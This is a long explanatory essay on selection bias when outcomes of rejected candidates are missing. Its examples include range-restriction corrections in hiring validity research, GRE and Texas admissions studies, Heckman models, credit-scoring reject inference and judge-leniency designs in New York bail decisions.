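Personnel psychology now has a major dispute over how much range restriction there usually is. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised decades of research estimating how well various selection methods predict job performance, and cognitive ability tests ranked near the top. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that many of these estimates were too high because researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the implications of that argument.

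Their argument depends on the difference between predictive and concurrent studies. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, they test current employees. Researchers could normally learn how much scores vary among applicants only from predictive studies, so they had taken their correction factors from these and applied them to all studies, about 80% of which were concurrent. But the employees in a concurrent study had almost never been hired on the basis of the test being studied. Sackett and colleagues calculated that range restriction would then usually be small, unless both the test correlated above 0.70 with whatever the employer had used to select applicants and the employer had hired no more than about one applicant in ten. They made no correction where they saw no sound basis for estimating the restriction.

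| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes come from newer data, and both columns include a correction for noise in the measures of job performance. Sackett and colleagues also cite an analysis of 113 studies from this century in which the figure for cognitive tests was only 0.23, perhaps because fewer jobs are now in manufacturing and more depend on teamwork.

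These estimates affect who gets hired. Of the methods compared, cognitive tests have the largest average difference between White and Black candidates, at 0.79 standard deviations. Under the old estimates, dropping the cognitive test from a combination of six selection methods would reduce the correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46. Under the new ones, the correlation would fall only from 0.61 to 0.56, so a firm would have to give up little accuracy to increase diversity.

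Critics replied that making no correction assumes that scores vary as much among employees as among applicants (u = 1). Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that the standard deviation among employees is typically around 70% of that among applicants for cognitive tests and around 90% for personality tests, so one policy for every method makes little sense. They also cite large older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found similar correlations, which would be surprising if only the predictive studies suffered from serious range restriction. Where applicants' scores are missing, they would use national figures for job applicants and reduce the standard deviation by about 10%, because applicants for any one job vary less than applicants in general.

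In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett's team answered an earlier critique by Oh and others. They said they support correction whenever the necessary information exists, but that reports of concurrent studies often don't mention how the employer had chosen its staff. They accept that restriction can be severe in some settings but consider those settings uncommon. The argument continued with *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), in which Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, including Oh and other critics of the revised estimates, defend the use of these tests in both hiring and admissions.

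Both sides have a point. A correction factor from one kind of study may not suit another, but leaving the correction out can only make a test look worse. Applying the formula above to the revised figure of 0.31 for cognitive tests gives 0.34 if employees' scores vary 90% as much as applicants', and 0.42 if they vary 70% as much. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes selection on the test itself. Choosing the right correction requires knowing how much scores varied among the people who applied for these jobs, often decades ago, and reanalysing the employees' scores cannot show that.

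Even an accurate average would be a poor guide for a single firm, because true correlations vary widely between settings. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues report that the middle 80% of them range from 0.18 to 0.66.

### False relations among the accepted

Selecting on two traits can create a relation between them among the people a firm hires that did not exist among the applicants. Suppose 400 people apply. Half do well on a test and half do well at interview, and the two results are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 100 people. The firm hires everyone who did well on at least one.

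| | Applicants | Hired | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, good interview | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| Good test, poor interview | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Poor test, good interview | 100 | 100 | 70% |
| Poor test, poor interview | 100 | 0 | 30% |

Among the hires, everyone with a poor test result had a good interview, but only half of those with a good test result did. The correlation between the two is now −0.5. Selection also produces a negative correlation with continuous scores. If two unrelated traits are normally distributed and a college admits the half of its applicants with the highest totals, the correlation between the traits is −0.47 among those admitted.

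This can make a useful test look worthless. In the table, a good test result raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points whatever the interview result. But 70% of hires succeed whether their test results were good or poor, because everyone hired with a poor test result had interviewed well. A firm that recorded interview results could compare hires who had equally good interviews, and would find the true difference in success rates, 90% against 70%. A firm that recorded only test results might well drop the test.

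A dispute over admission to US physics doctorates shows how hard this problem is to settle in practice. Applicants have commonly taken the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which includes quantitative and verbal tests and a separate physics test. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, collected records for 3,962 students who started between 2000 and 2010, about 13% of all those who entered such programmes. They predicted who would complete the doctorate from undergraduate grades, GRE scores, demographic traits and the programme's ranking (in three tiers). Grades were a significant predictor in all four models, the quantitative test in two and the physics test in none.

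In *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019), the physicist Michael Weissman argued that the study contained several statistical errors. One was comparing students within tiers. A student with low GRE scores at a top programme probably had other strengths, such as excellent research experience or references, which the data didn't include. Within a tier, low scores therefore go with other strengths, which hides some of the scores' predictive value, as in the hiring example. Weissman also objected that the study treated the lack of a significant effect as evidence of no effect, and that it entered correlated scores into the model together. When two tests measure partly the same thing, their separate effects are hard to estimate, so each can look weak.

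Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020), in *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria"*, defended the use of tiers, arguing that highly ranked programmes may fund and mentor their students differently. A model that ignored this could attribute the effects of better support to GRE scores. They also fitted a model without tiers and found almost the same effect for the physics test, with a P value of 0.06.

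That check doesn't answer the objection, because the researchers subtracted each programme's average score from its students' scores before fitting the model. They were therefore still comparing students within the same programme, where the trade-off between scores and other strengths arises. The estimate is also imprecise. It implies that a student 50 percentile points above another has about 34% higher odds of completing the doctorate, but the data are compatible with anything from no difference to 80% higher odds.

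Some of the figures in the response support Weissman. The researchers compared models on a measure that rewards good predictions and penalises extra variables, and treated differences of up to 2 as ties. Among all students, dropping the three GRE scores and keeping only grades made the model worse by 7.6, so by their own standard the scores carried some information. But for American women the model with grades alone was better by 4.5, and for American men the two models tied.

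Range restriction on the quantitative test was also greater than Miller and colleagues suggest in their response. The middle half of the students in the study spanned 10 percentile points on that test, compared with 22 for everyone who took it and intended to study physics. Miller and colleagues describe this as about two-thirds of the full spread, but it is less than half. The restriction was milder on the physics test, where the spans were 43 and 49 points.

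Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2021), part of the same team, took another approach in *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA*. They studied 1,955 American students from these records and also modelled a programme's ranking as a step on the way to a doctorate, instead of holding it constant. Of the admissions measures they tested, only undergraduate grades significantly predicted completion, although physics test scores were weakly related to graduate grades. Men's median score on the physics test was 18 percentile points above women's, but men and women got equally good graduate grades. That could mean that the test underrates women, or that programmes admitted women with lower scores only if they were stronger in other ways. The records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Verostek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how rejected applicants would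 have performed.

A letter in *The usefulness of GRE scores* (Physics Today) concludes that the original study does not show that the scores lack predictive power. That seems right, but the study doesn't show that they have much predictive power either. To measure their predictive power from admissions records, researchers would need to know what else the programmes considered, or find students whom a university admitted without looking at their scores.

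### Admission by class rank in Texas

Texas has many such students. To preserve diversity after a court ruled against race-based admissions, the state required its selective public universities to accept anyone who graduated in the top 10% of their high school class. These students still had to take a college entrance exam, the SAT or ACT, but their scores didn't affect whether they got in. Students with low scores therefore didn't need to make up for them with anything beyond the class rank that everyone in the group had.

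Black, Cortes and Lincove (2014), in *Efficacy vs. Equity*, followed 21,679 of these students, who left high school in 2008 or 2009. Among students at the same university and in the same subject area, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the entrance exam averaged 0.45 more grade points in their first semester (on a four-point scale) and were 10.6 percentage points more likely to graduate within four years. The state's high school exit exam was a somewhat weaker predictor, with differences of 0.38 grade points and 7.9 percentage points.

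The state's rule removed selection by the universities, but students could still choose where to go. If students with low exam results chose a demanding university only when they were unusually motivated, comparisons of students within universities would be biased in the same way as comparisons of doctoral students within tiers. The researchers therefore predicted each student's choice from the distance between their high school and each public university, assuming that distance is unrelated to ability. The estimates for the entrance exam fell only slightly, to 0.40 grade points and 9.8 percentage points.

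Some selection remains, because about 28% of the eligible students who applied to a public university or college in Texas did not enrol at one of the selective public universities. Some of them left for private universities or other states. Class rank also means different things at different schools, so part of the entrance exam's predictive power may reflect the quality of a student's schooling. Black and colleagues cite a California study by Jesse Rothstein that found much of the SAT's predictive power came from its correlation with the demographic make-up of high schools.

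The entrance exam predicted grades more strongly for Black students than for White students, with an extra standard deviation in exam score associated with 0.50 more grade points for Black students and 0.35 for White students. Black and colleagues suggest that White students have better access to exam coaching, which raises scores without improving readiness for college, but they did not observe who had been coached.

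Texas had admitted students with a wide range of exam results, so the researchers had actual outcomes for those whom a minimum result would have excluded. They could therefore work out what would have happened if Texas had also required a minimum.

| Added requirement | Students excluded | White students excluded | Hispanic students excluded | Black students excluded | Four-year graduation rate of the rest |
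|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46.4% |
| Entrance exam above the state average | 19% | 8% | 40% | 49% | 49.5% |

These figures imply that about a third of the excluded students graduated within four years. Most admissions records would not show those 1,400 or so successes. A stricter rule requiring a result half a standard deviation above average would have raised the graduation rate to 52.3% but excluded 40% of all students, including 69% of Hispanic students and 73% of Black students. Requiring an above-average result in the exit exam would have excluded only 3% of students but raised the graduation rate by 0.6 points.

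The universities would have filled the places left vacant in the simulation with other applicants, mostly from below the top 10%, where the automatic rule did not apply. They had admitted some applicants from this group, but through a selective process that relied on qualities missing from the researchers' data. Black and colleagues therefore did not estimate how well the replacements would have done, so the simulation does not show how well the universities would have done overall.

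## Modelling selection on unrecorded information

If interviewers act on unrecorded impressions, the people they hire may be more able than rejected applicants with the same recorded traits, and weighting the hires can't correct for this. In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman proposed a way to correct for such impressions without knowing what they were. His method requires an assumption about how the unrecorded factors vary among applicants. It works much better if the firm can find something that affects who gets hired but is unrelated to ability.

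### Heckman's two equations

Suppose the outcome is a supervisor's rating out of 100. One equation describes acceptance and the other describes ability:

D = 1 if a + V > 0

Y* = b + ε.

Here a and b are the parts that recorded traits predict, usually as weighted sums. V is everything else that influenced the decision, and ε is everything else that affects ability. V and ε both average zero across all applicants, and Heckman assumed they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of ε is σ. The units of V are arbitrary, so we can set its standard deviation to 1.

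If ρ is zero, the interviewers' unrecorded impressions are unrelated to ability, and outcomes are missing at random. If ρ is positive, the interviewers noticed real signs of ability. If ρ is negative, the people they favoured for unrecorded reasons were worse than others with the same traits, as could happen if a manager hires his less able friends.

Joint normality means that ε equals ρσV plus noise unrelated to V. The firm hires only applicants whose V is above −a, so the average ε among hires depends on the average V above that point. Let φ be the standard normal density, and let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, which is also the chance of acceptance. Then

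E[V | V > −a] = (1/Φ(a)) × ∫ vφ(v) dv = φ(a)/Φ(a),

where the integral runs from −a to infinity. It equals φ(−a) because the slope of φ(v) is −vφ(v), and φ(−a) equals φ(a) because the curve is symmetric. The average rating of hires is therefore

E[Y* | D = 1] = b + ρσ × φ(a)/Φ(a).

Economists call φ(a)/Φ(a) the inverse Mills ratio. It is 0.20 for applicants with a 90% chance of acceptance, 0.80 for those with a 50% chance and 1.50 for those with a one-in-six chance. If ρ is positive, someone hired despite a low chance of acceptance must have impressed the interviewers in some unrecorded way, and so is probably better than their file would lead us to expect.

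The firm can estimate the model in two steps.

1. Using all applicants, it fits a probit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal distribution) that predicts acceptance from recorded traits. This gives a value of a, and therefore a ratio, for every applicant.
2. Using only the hires, it regresses ratings on the traits and the ratio. The coefficient on the ratio estimates ρσ, and the others give b.

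The expected rating of a rejected applicant is then b − ρσ × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)). The usual standard errors from the second regression are wrong, because the ratio is an estimate and the regression's errors vary more for some hires than for others. Statistical software can correct the standard errors for both problems.

Heckman applied the method to women's wages, which are known only for women with jobs. Suppose having children affects whether a woman takes a job but not the wage employers would offer her. A regression on working women can still show a link between children and wages, which an analyst might mistake for discrimination.

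### What an exclusion restriction adds

Suppose a firm gets the same kind of applicants all year but has more vacancies in spring. It hires half of its spring applicants, and they average 68. In autumn it hires one in six, and they average 75. An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some factor changes who is accepted but has no link to true ability, and here that factor is the number of vacancies. Since b is the same in both seasons,

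b + 0.80ρσ = 68

b + 1.50ρσ = 75.

So ρσ is 10 and b is 60. The rejected applicants would have averaged 52 in spring and 57 in autumn. (Interviewers who differ in leniency can serve the same purpose as the seasons.)

The answer will be wrong if the applicants differ between seasons. If autumn applicants are 3 points better, ρσ is only 5.7 and spring applicants average 63, not 60. The firm can check whether recorded traits differ between seasons, but not whether unrecorded ability does. A third season would allow another check. If the firm hired 90% of summer applicants, the model would predict an average of 62 among those hired. An average of 66 would show that the restriction or the assumption of a normal distribution was wrong.

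Now suppose the firm has no such factor and knows only whether applicants are experienced. It hires half of the experienced applicants and a sixth of the others. Experience may affect ability, so b can differ between the two groups, which leaves the firm with two equations and three unknowns.

With a trait that takes many values, such as a test score, the two-step procedure gives an estimate even without an exclusion restriction, because the model assumes that b is linear in the test score while the ratio is curved. But the curve is slight: as a rises from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.53 to 1.14, 0.80, 0.51 and 0.29. The firm would be estimating the interviewers' hidden knowledge from a small bend in the relation between test scores and ratings. If the relation bends because high scores matter less beyond some point, the estimate will be wrong.

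The shape of the error distribution matters just as much. Suppose a group of applicants have identical recorded traits, and interviewers judge their ability perfectly and hire the half who would get ratings above 60. The hires' ratings average 68 and look like the upper half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Distribution of ability | Hires | Average of hires | Average of rejected | Average of all |
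|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Upper half of the bell curve | 68 | 52 | 60 |
| Same upper half, lower half twice as wide | Upper half of the bell curve | 68 | 44 | 56 |

Both distributions predict the same acceptance rate and ratings among hires, so no test on the firm's records could distinguish them. An exclusion restriction such as the number of vacancies would help, because in a season with more vacancies the firm would hire some people from the lower half and see how they did.

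### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders have tried to solve this problem for decades, because they build credit scores from the repayment records of people they accepted. In what they call reject inference, they assign outcomes to refused applicants so that they can include those applicants when building a new score.

Assigning outcomes to refused applicants adds information only if the outcomes reflect outside information, such as good evidence that refused applicants default 1.5 times as often as similar accepted ones. Suppose instead that a model trained on accepted borrowers predicts that 30% of a certain kind of refused applicant would default, and the lender labels 30% of them as defaulters. Retraining the model with these labels will produce roughly the same prediction.

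In the 2000s, Jonathan Crook and John Banasik tested reject inference on unusual data that showed whether people a lender would normally have refused repaid their loans. They mostly found that the method improved predictions little or not at all, although reweighting helped more when the lender accepted fewer applicants.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used similar data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The data covered 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications, with 2,409 traits for each. Monedo had also approved another 1,967 randomly chosen applications without screening them. A loan counted as a default if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. The default rate was 39% among the loans accepted in the ordinary way and 66% among those approved at random.

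These figures are not quite consistent. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants had defaulted, the default rate among ordinary applications would have been only 58%. Kozodoi and colleagues give Monedo's past acceptance rate as 20–40%, so the dataset may contain only some of the refused applications. With an acceptance rate of 30%, an overall default rate of 66% would mean that about 78% of refused applicants would have defaulted.

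Their own method, bias-aware self-learning, assigns outcomes to only some of the refused applicants:

1. It discards refused applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones, since predictions for them are unreliable, and those who are very similar, since they add little.
2. A simple logistic regression, trained on accepted loans, predicts the risk of a random sample of the rest. The method labels only those with the most extreme predictions, and labels more as defaulters than as good borrowers.
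3. A more flexible model, made of many decision trees, learns from the accepted loans and the newly labelled applicants.
4. The process repeats until the model's estimated performance stops improving.

The table compares this with common methods. All results come from the randomly approved loans, and the last column shows the default rate if the lender accepted the safest 20–40% of applicants.

| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Default rate |
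|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | None | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | Assumes nobody would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Credit bureau labels | Assigns outcomes from an outside credit score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | Labels as defaulters those above a predicted risk | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | Labels an assumed share of each score band as defaulters | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the full pool | 0.804 | 23.5% |
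| Two-step Heckman model | Models acceptance and default together | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels a selected few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The best method would have prevented about 18 defaults per 1,000 loans. The only other methods that lowered the default rate were reweighting and the Heckman model, each by less than half a percentage point. Bivariate probit, a version of Heckman's approach for yes-or-no outcomes, raised it to 30.2%.

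The new method still has no outcomes for refused applicants. Unlike logistic regression, decision trees can't extend a trend beyond the data they learned from. Part of the method's advantage may come from using the regression to label some refused applicants, which lets the trees learn from its extrapolation. The gain therefore depends on whether the pattern among accepted borrowers continues among the refused applicants most similar to them. Monedo could check this only because it had made some loans at random.

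Using refused applicants to evaluate a score helped more than using them to build one. To evaluate a new score, Kozodoi and colleagues give each refused applicant a random outcome, with the probability of default taken from an existing score. They calculate the new score's performance on all applicants, repeat this with fresh random outcomes and average the results. Estimates of the AUC based on accepted loans alone were typically wrong by 0.123, and the procedure reduced this error to 0.011. Rough guesses about refused applicants are useful because leaving out the riskiest applicants distorts the results so badly. In a simulation, the default rate estimated from accepted loans alone was 1.4%, when the true rate was 21%.

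The procedure could still mislead a lender about bias. If the old score overstates the risk of group B, the random outcomes will too, and a new score that repeats the error will look accurate.

The researchers estimate that a lender using the new training method would earn up to 2.1 cents more per dollar lent than if it ignored refused applicants in training. Better evaluation would help a lender decide how many applicants to accept, and they put the gain from this at up to 5.7 cents in one place and about 8 cents in another. They based all these figures on typical US loan sizes and interest rates, not Monedo's own.

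Heckman's model may have done little for Monedo because an automated system made its lending decisions, so unrecorded information could have little influence on them. In simulations where staff overrode the system on the basis of a hidden trait, Heckman's model beat the new method when staff changed more than about 20% of decisions. When the system decided alone, Heckman's model performed very badly. A lender can therefore get some idea of whether to use the model by counting how often staff override automated decisions.

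### Known totals and limits on bias

Outside facts can replace some of the assumptions about error distributions. If the firm in the earlier example had known that 44% of all applicants from group B would succeed, it could have concluded that its evaluator was harsh, not that the pool was weaker.

In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) use such totals in a model of medical testing. In the model, a doctor is more likely to test a patient whose risk is higher, including risk that only the doctor can see. Recorded traits such as age or ethnicity may also affect testing directly. These direct effects are bias parameters because they measure how far testing departs from what risk alone would predict. Heckman's model is a special case, and the researchers note that without further constraints, only the model's assumed form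 identifies its parameters, and only weakly.

They add two constraints: the known prevalence of the disease in the whole population, and an "expertise constraint", which says that certain traits affect the decision to test a patient only through the patient's risk of disease.

A hiring example shows how the expertise constraint helps. Suppose each year of experience raises expected ratings by 2 points and raises a, the acceptance index in Heckman's model, by 0.2. If interviewers care about experience only as a sign of ability, they must give each point of ability a weight of 0.2/2 = 0.1. Now suppose applicants from group B are 1 point less able than similar applicants from group A, but their index is 0.5 lower. Ability explains 0.1 of this gap, and the other 0.4 is a penalty equivalent to 4 points of ability. But if interviewers give experience twice the weight it deserves, the true weight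 on ability is 0.05, and the penalty is equivalent to 9 points. The estimated bias therefore depends heavily on whether interviewers weight experience correctly.

Balachandar and colleagues applied their model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women. They allowed age, ethnicity, deprivation and genetic risk to affect testing directly, but not the other traits.

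Without the known prevalence, the model estimated that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. Young women who get tested tend to have a special reason for concern, so their cancer rate overstates the risk for young women in general. With the prevalence included, the estimated risk rose with age, as expected.

The researchers also checked the model against data it had not used. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. Women who return may differ from those who don't, but such checks on people with missing outcomes are rare. The model had no data on family history, yet 15.6% of the women it inferred to have the most unrecorded risk had relatives with breast cancer, compared with 7.5% of those with the least. It estimated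 that Black and Asian women were less likely to be tested than others at equal risk, but the data included too few of them to rule out equal testing rates.

A user could notice a false constraint by looking for implausible results of this kind, or by changing the constraint. In the 2023 version of *Domain Constraints*, raising or lowering the assumed rate among untested women by half barely changed the estimates, but the researchers warn that a wildly wrong figure, such as zero, could produce false results. Totals will be harder for employers to obtain than for doctors, because nobody records how many applicants could do a particular job.

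### Treating consistent decisions as outcomes

When experts always reject a certain kind of candidate, overlap fails, but their agreement may be informative. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes using experts' decisions as outcomes where those decisions are consistent, and recorded outcomes elsewhere.

Usually only one expert has assessed each case, so the researchers train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where its confidence is at least 95%. They then test how much each prediction would change if they gave slightly more weight to any one expert's past decisions. If a prediction depends on only one or two experts, it may reflect their personal habits, so the researchers ignore it.

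The researchers tested this with real emergency department records and 20 simulated experts. The task was to identify patients who needed priority care, which in the simulation included everyone who was later hospitalised, was in severe pain or was over 65. The recorded outcome was hospitalisation, which was available for every patient in these simulations but missed some patients who needed priority care. The table shows how well the models ranked patients by true need.

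| Simulated experts | AUC, recorded outcomes only | AUC, consistent decisions added |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate about most patients, guess about the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method can handle bias that only some experts have, or that only sometimes affects their decisions, because the experts' decisions about women are then too inconsistent to count as outcomes. It fails when all the experts share an absolute bias. The method depends on the assumption that experts who agree are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be tested with the data.

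They suggest treating a large change in how often the model selects people from different groups as a warning sign of bias. When every expert turned away every woman, adding their decisions moved the gap between women's and men's selection rates by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the milder cases of bias. A large change isn't proof of bias, since expert decisions might be correcting a flaw in the recorded outcome. But a firm whose interviewers have never hired anyone without a degree should be especially careful, because the method would record every applicant without a degree as a failure.

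### Asking experts to guess the missing outcomes

Experts can also estimate how each rejected candidate would have done. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such estimates for patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Doctors often withdraw life support when they think recovery is very unlikely. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. A model that counts these deaths as failures to recover will partly learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

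Of 2,497 cardiac arrest patients at one US hospital, 1,068 had a known outcome, and 68% of them recovered. For the other 1,429, doctors had withdrawn life support, or organ failure or another cardiac arrest had cut recovery short. Three to five clinicians read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Most of their estimates were 1% or less.

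The researchers then trained models to fit both the known outcomes and the clinicians' estimates, with different weights on each.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Mean squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from clinicians' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

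The AUC barely changes, because it depends only on how the models rank patients, but the predicted probabilities change a lot. The second and third models have a higher squared error on known cases than the roughly 0.218 that would result from giving every patient a 68% chance of recovery. This is partly because they also gave extra weight to patients with known poor outcomes, 8 times the normal weight in the second model and 32 times in the third. A decision-tree model that used the clinicians' average estimate as the outcome did better on known cases, with a squared error of 0.173, and its predictions differed from the clinicians' estimates by an average of 0.164.

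Shen and colleagues leave users to choose how to make this trade-off, and they stress that a model can agree with clinicians and still be wrong. The trade-off arises because a model has to give the same probability to patients with the same nine recorded traits. If many such patients with known outcomes recovered, and clinicians think that almost none of those with unknown outcomes would have, no single probability can fit both groups. Either the second group was sicker in ways that the traits don't capture, or the clinicians were too pessimistic. The same uncertainty arises over whether a pool of candidates is weaker or its evaluator is harsh.

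To test whether clinicians are too pessimistic, researchers could include some patients whose outcomes are known, hide those outcomes and compare the clinicians' estimates with them. Clinicians who did well on this test might still be wrong about patients from whom doctors usually withdraw treatment, because they would rarely have seen what happens to such patients when treatment continues.

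## Using decision-makers who differ in leniency

Decision-makers differ in leniency, the share of comparable candidates they accept, so one may reject a candidate whom another might have accepted. If an organisation assigns candidates to decision-makers more or less at random, the lenient decision-makers' records contain outcomes for the kinds of people whom strict ones reject.

### Extending the line to full acceptance

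Suppose a court randomly assigns defendants to three bail judges, so each judge sees the same mix of people. Misconduct means failing to return to court or being arrested again before the case ends.

| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released | Cases of misconduct per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 14% | 8.4 |
| Middle | 75% | 17% | 12.75 |
| Lenient | 90% | 20% | 18 |

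Misconduct rises by 3 percentage points for every extra 15 points of leniency, presumably because the more lenient judges release riskier people. If the line continues, a judge who released everyone would see misconduct in 22% of cases. Since all three judges see the same mix, 22% is also the average risk of each judge's defendants. For the middle judge,

0.22 = 0.75 × 0.17 + 0.25 × m,

where m is the rate at which the defendants she detained would have committed misconduct. Solving this gives 37%, more than twice the rate among the people she released.

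The earlier example of a firm with more vacancies in spring than in autumn used the same kind of variation, but relied on a normal distribution to determine how quality changes with the acceptance rate. Here the judges' records show the shape of that relationship, at least up to a release rate of 90%.

The answer depends on three assumptions. The first is that cases are assigned to judges at random, at least among those heard at the same place and time. The second is an exclusion restriction, which requires that a judge's leniency be linked to misconduct only through the decision to release. Suppose the lenient judge also arranges reminders for everyone she releases, and these cut their misconduct rate from 22% to 20%. Without the reminders, the best-fitting line would have reached 24.3% at full release, so the estimate of 22% is too low. The error would be the same if her rate were 20% because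 the court had sent her safer defendants.

The third assumption is that the line can be extended from a release rate of 90% to 100%. No judge releases the defendants in this range, so the analyst needs either a judge who releases almost everyone or a good reason to trust the extension. A straight line implies that 40% of the defendants the lenient judge detains would commit misconduct if released. If the line actually curves, that figure could be quite different.

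| Misconduct rate in the last tenth | Average risk of all defendants | Rate among those the middle judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 29% |
| 40% (straight line) | 22% | 37% |
| 60% | 24% | 45% |
| 80% | 26% | 53% |

If we assume nothing about the last tenth, the average risk must be between 18% and 28%, and the rate among the middle judge's detainees must be between 21% and 61%. These worst-case bounds are much narrower than those we could get from her records alone.

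A more flexible curve magnifies noise, so it is not necessarily safer. If the lenient judge had seen misconduct in 19% of the people she released instead of 20%, the straight line's estimate for full release would fall by about 1.2 points, to 20.8%, and the quadratic curve's would fall by about 2.2 points, to 19.8%.

This method suits bail because judges release most defendants. It works less well for the hiring firm, which accepts only 30% of its applicants. Suppose the firm has three interviewers who hire 20%, 30% and 40% of applicants, and 83%, 80% and 77% of their hires succeed. A straight line through these success rates falls to 59% at full acceptance, which implies that half of the rejected applicants would have succeeded. But this estimate extrapolates 60 percentage points beyond the most lenient interviewer's hiring rate. The worst-case bounds from her records are 31% and 91%, only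 slightly narrower than the firm's earlier bounds of 24% and 94%.

### Bail decisions in New York City

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, applied this method to 595,186 cases that 268 New York judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. They wanted to know how much of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants would remain if the two groups were equally risky. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. Among those released, 26.6% of white defendants and 33.2% of Black defendants committed misconduct.

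Judges in the city rotate through day and night shifts, and a coordinator spreads cases across the open courtrooms. Most defendants appear soon after their arrest, so it would be hard to choose a particular judge. The researchers compared cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year, which reduced the measured racial gap in release rates to 6.8 percentage points.

To test whether assignment was random within these groups, they checked whether defendants' traits predicted the leniency of their judge. Most of the relationships were tiny. A joint test of all the traits gave p-values of 0.300 for white defendants and 0.101 for Black defendants, so relationships this strong would arise by chance about 30% and 10% of the time. The second p-value is low enough to cause slight concern, but it isn't strong evidence of a problem. The exclusion restriction can't be tested fully,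 but the researchers argue that it is reasonable because bail judges make only one decision in a case and other judges handle the trial.

For each race, they then plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended three kinds of curve to a release rate of 100%. The local linear curve gives the most weight to the judges with the highest release rates.

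| Curve | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants | Release gap at equal risk (points) | Share of the 6.8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 | 62% |

The local linear estimates and citywide release rates together suggest that about 61% of detained white defendants and 67% of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Treating outcomes as missing at random would therefore have badly understated the risk, unless recorded traits explained most of the difference between released and detained defendants.

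### Correcting the raw gap

The fourth column of the table shows disparate impact, which here means a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. The researchers take the term from US law, where it refers to a practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification, intentionally or not.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), a set of slides on an earlier version of the study, illustrates the correction with an imaginary judge. In every group, the judge releases 80% of the defendants who would comply and 20% of those who would commit misconduct.

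| Group | Would comply | Released | Would commit misconduct | Released | Overall release rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 75 | 60 | 25 | 5 | 65% |
| High-risk | 25 | 20 | 75 | 15 | 35% |

The raw gap is 30 points, even though the judge treats people of equal true risk identically. An analyst knows the numbers released in each category, and she doesn't need to know how each detained person would have behaved. If she knows that the average risk in a group is μ, she can calculate

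share of compliers released = P(released and complied) / (1 − μ)

share of the others released = P(released and committed misconduct) / μ.

For the low-risk group, μ is 0.25, so these shares are 0.60/0.75 = 80% and 0.05/0.25 = 20%. The high-risk group has the same shares, so the gap disappears. When gaps remain, Arnold and colleagues average them, weighting the gap among defendants who would comply by their share of all defendants, and the other gap by the share who would not.

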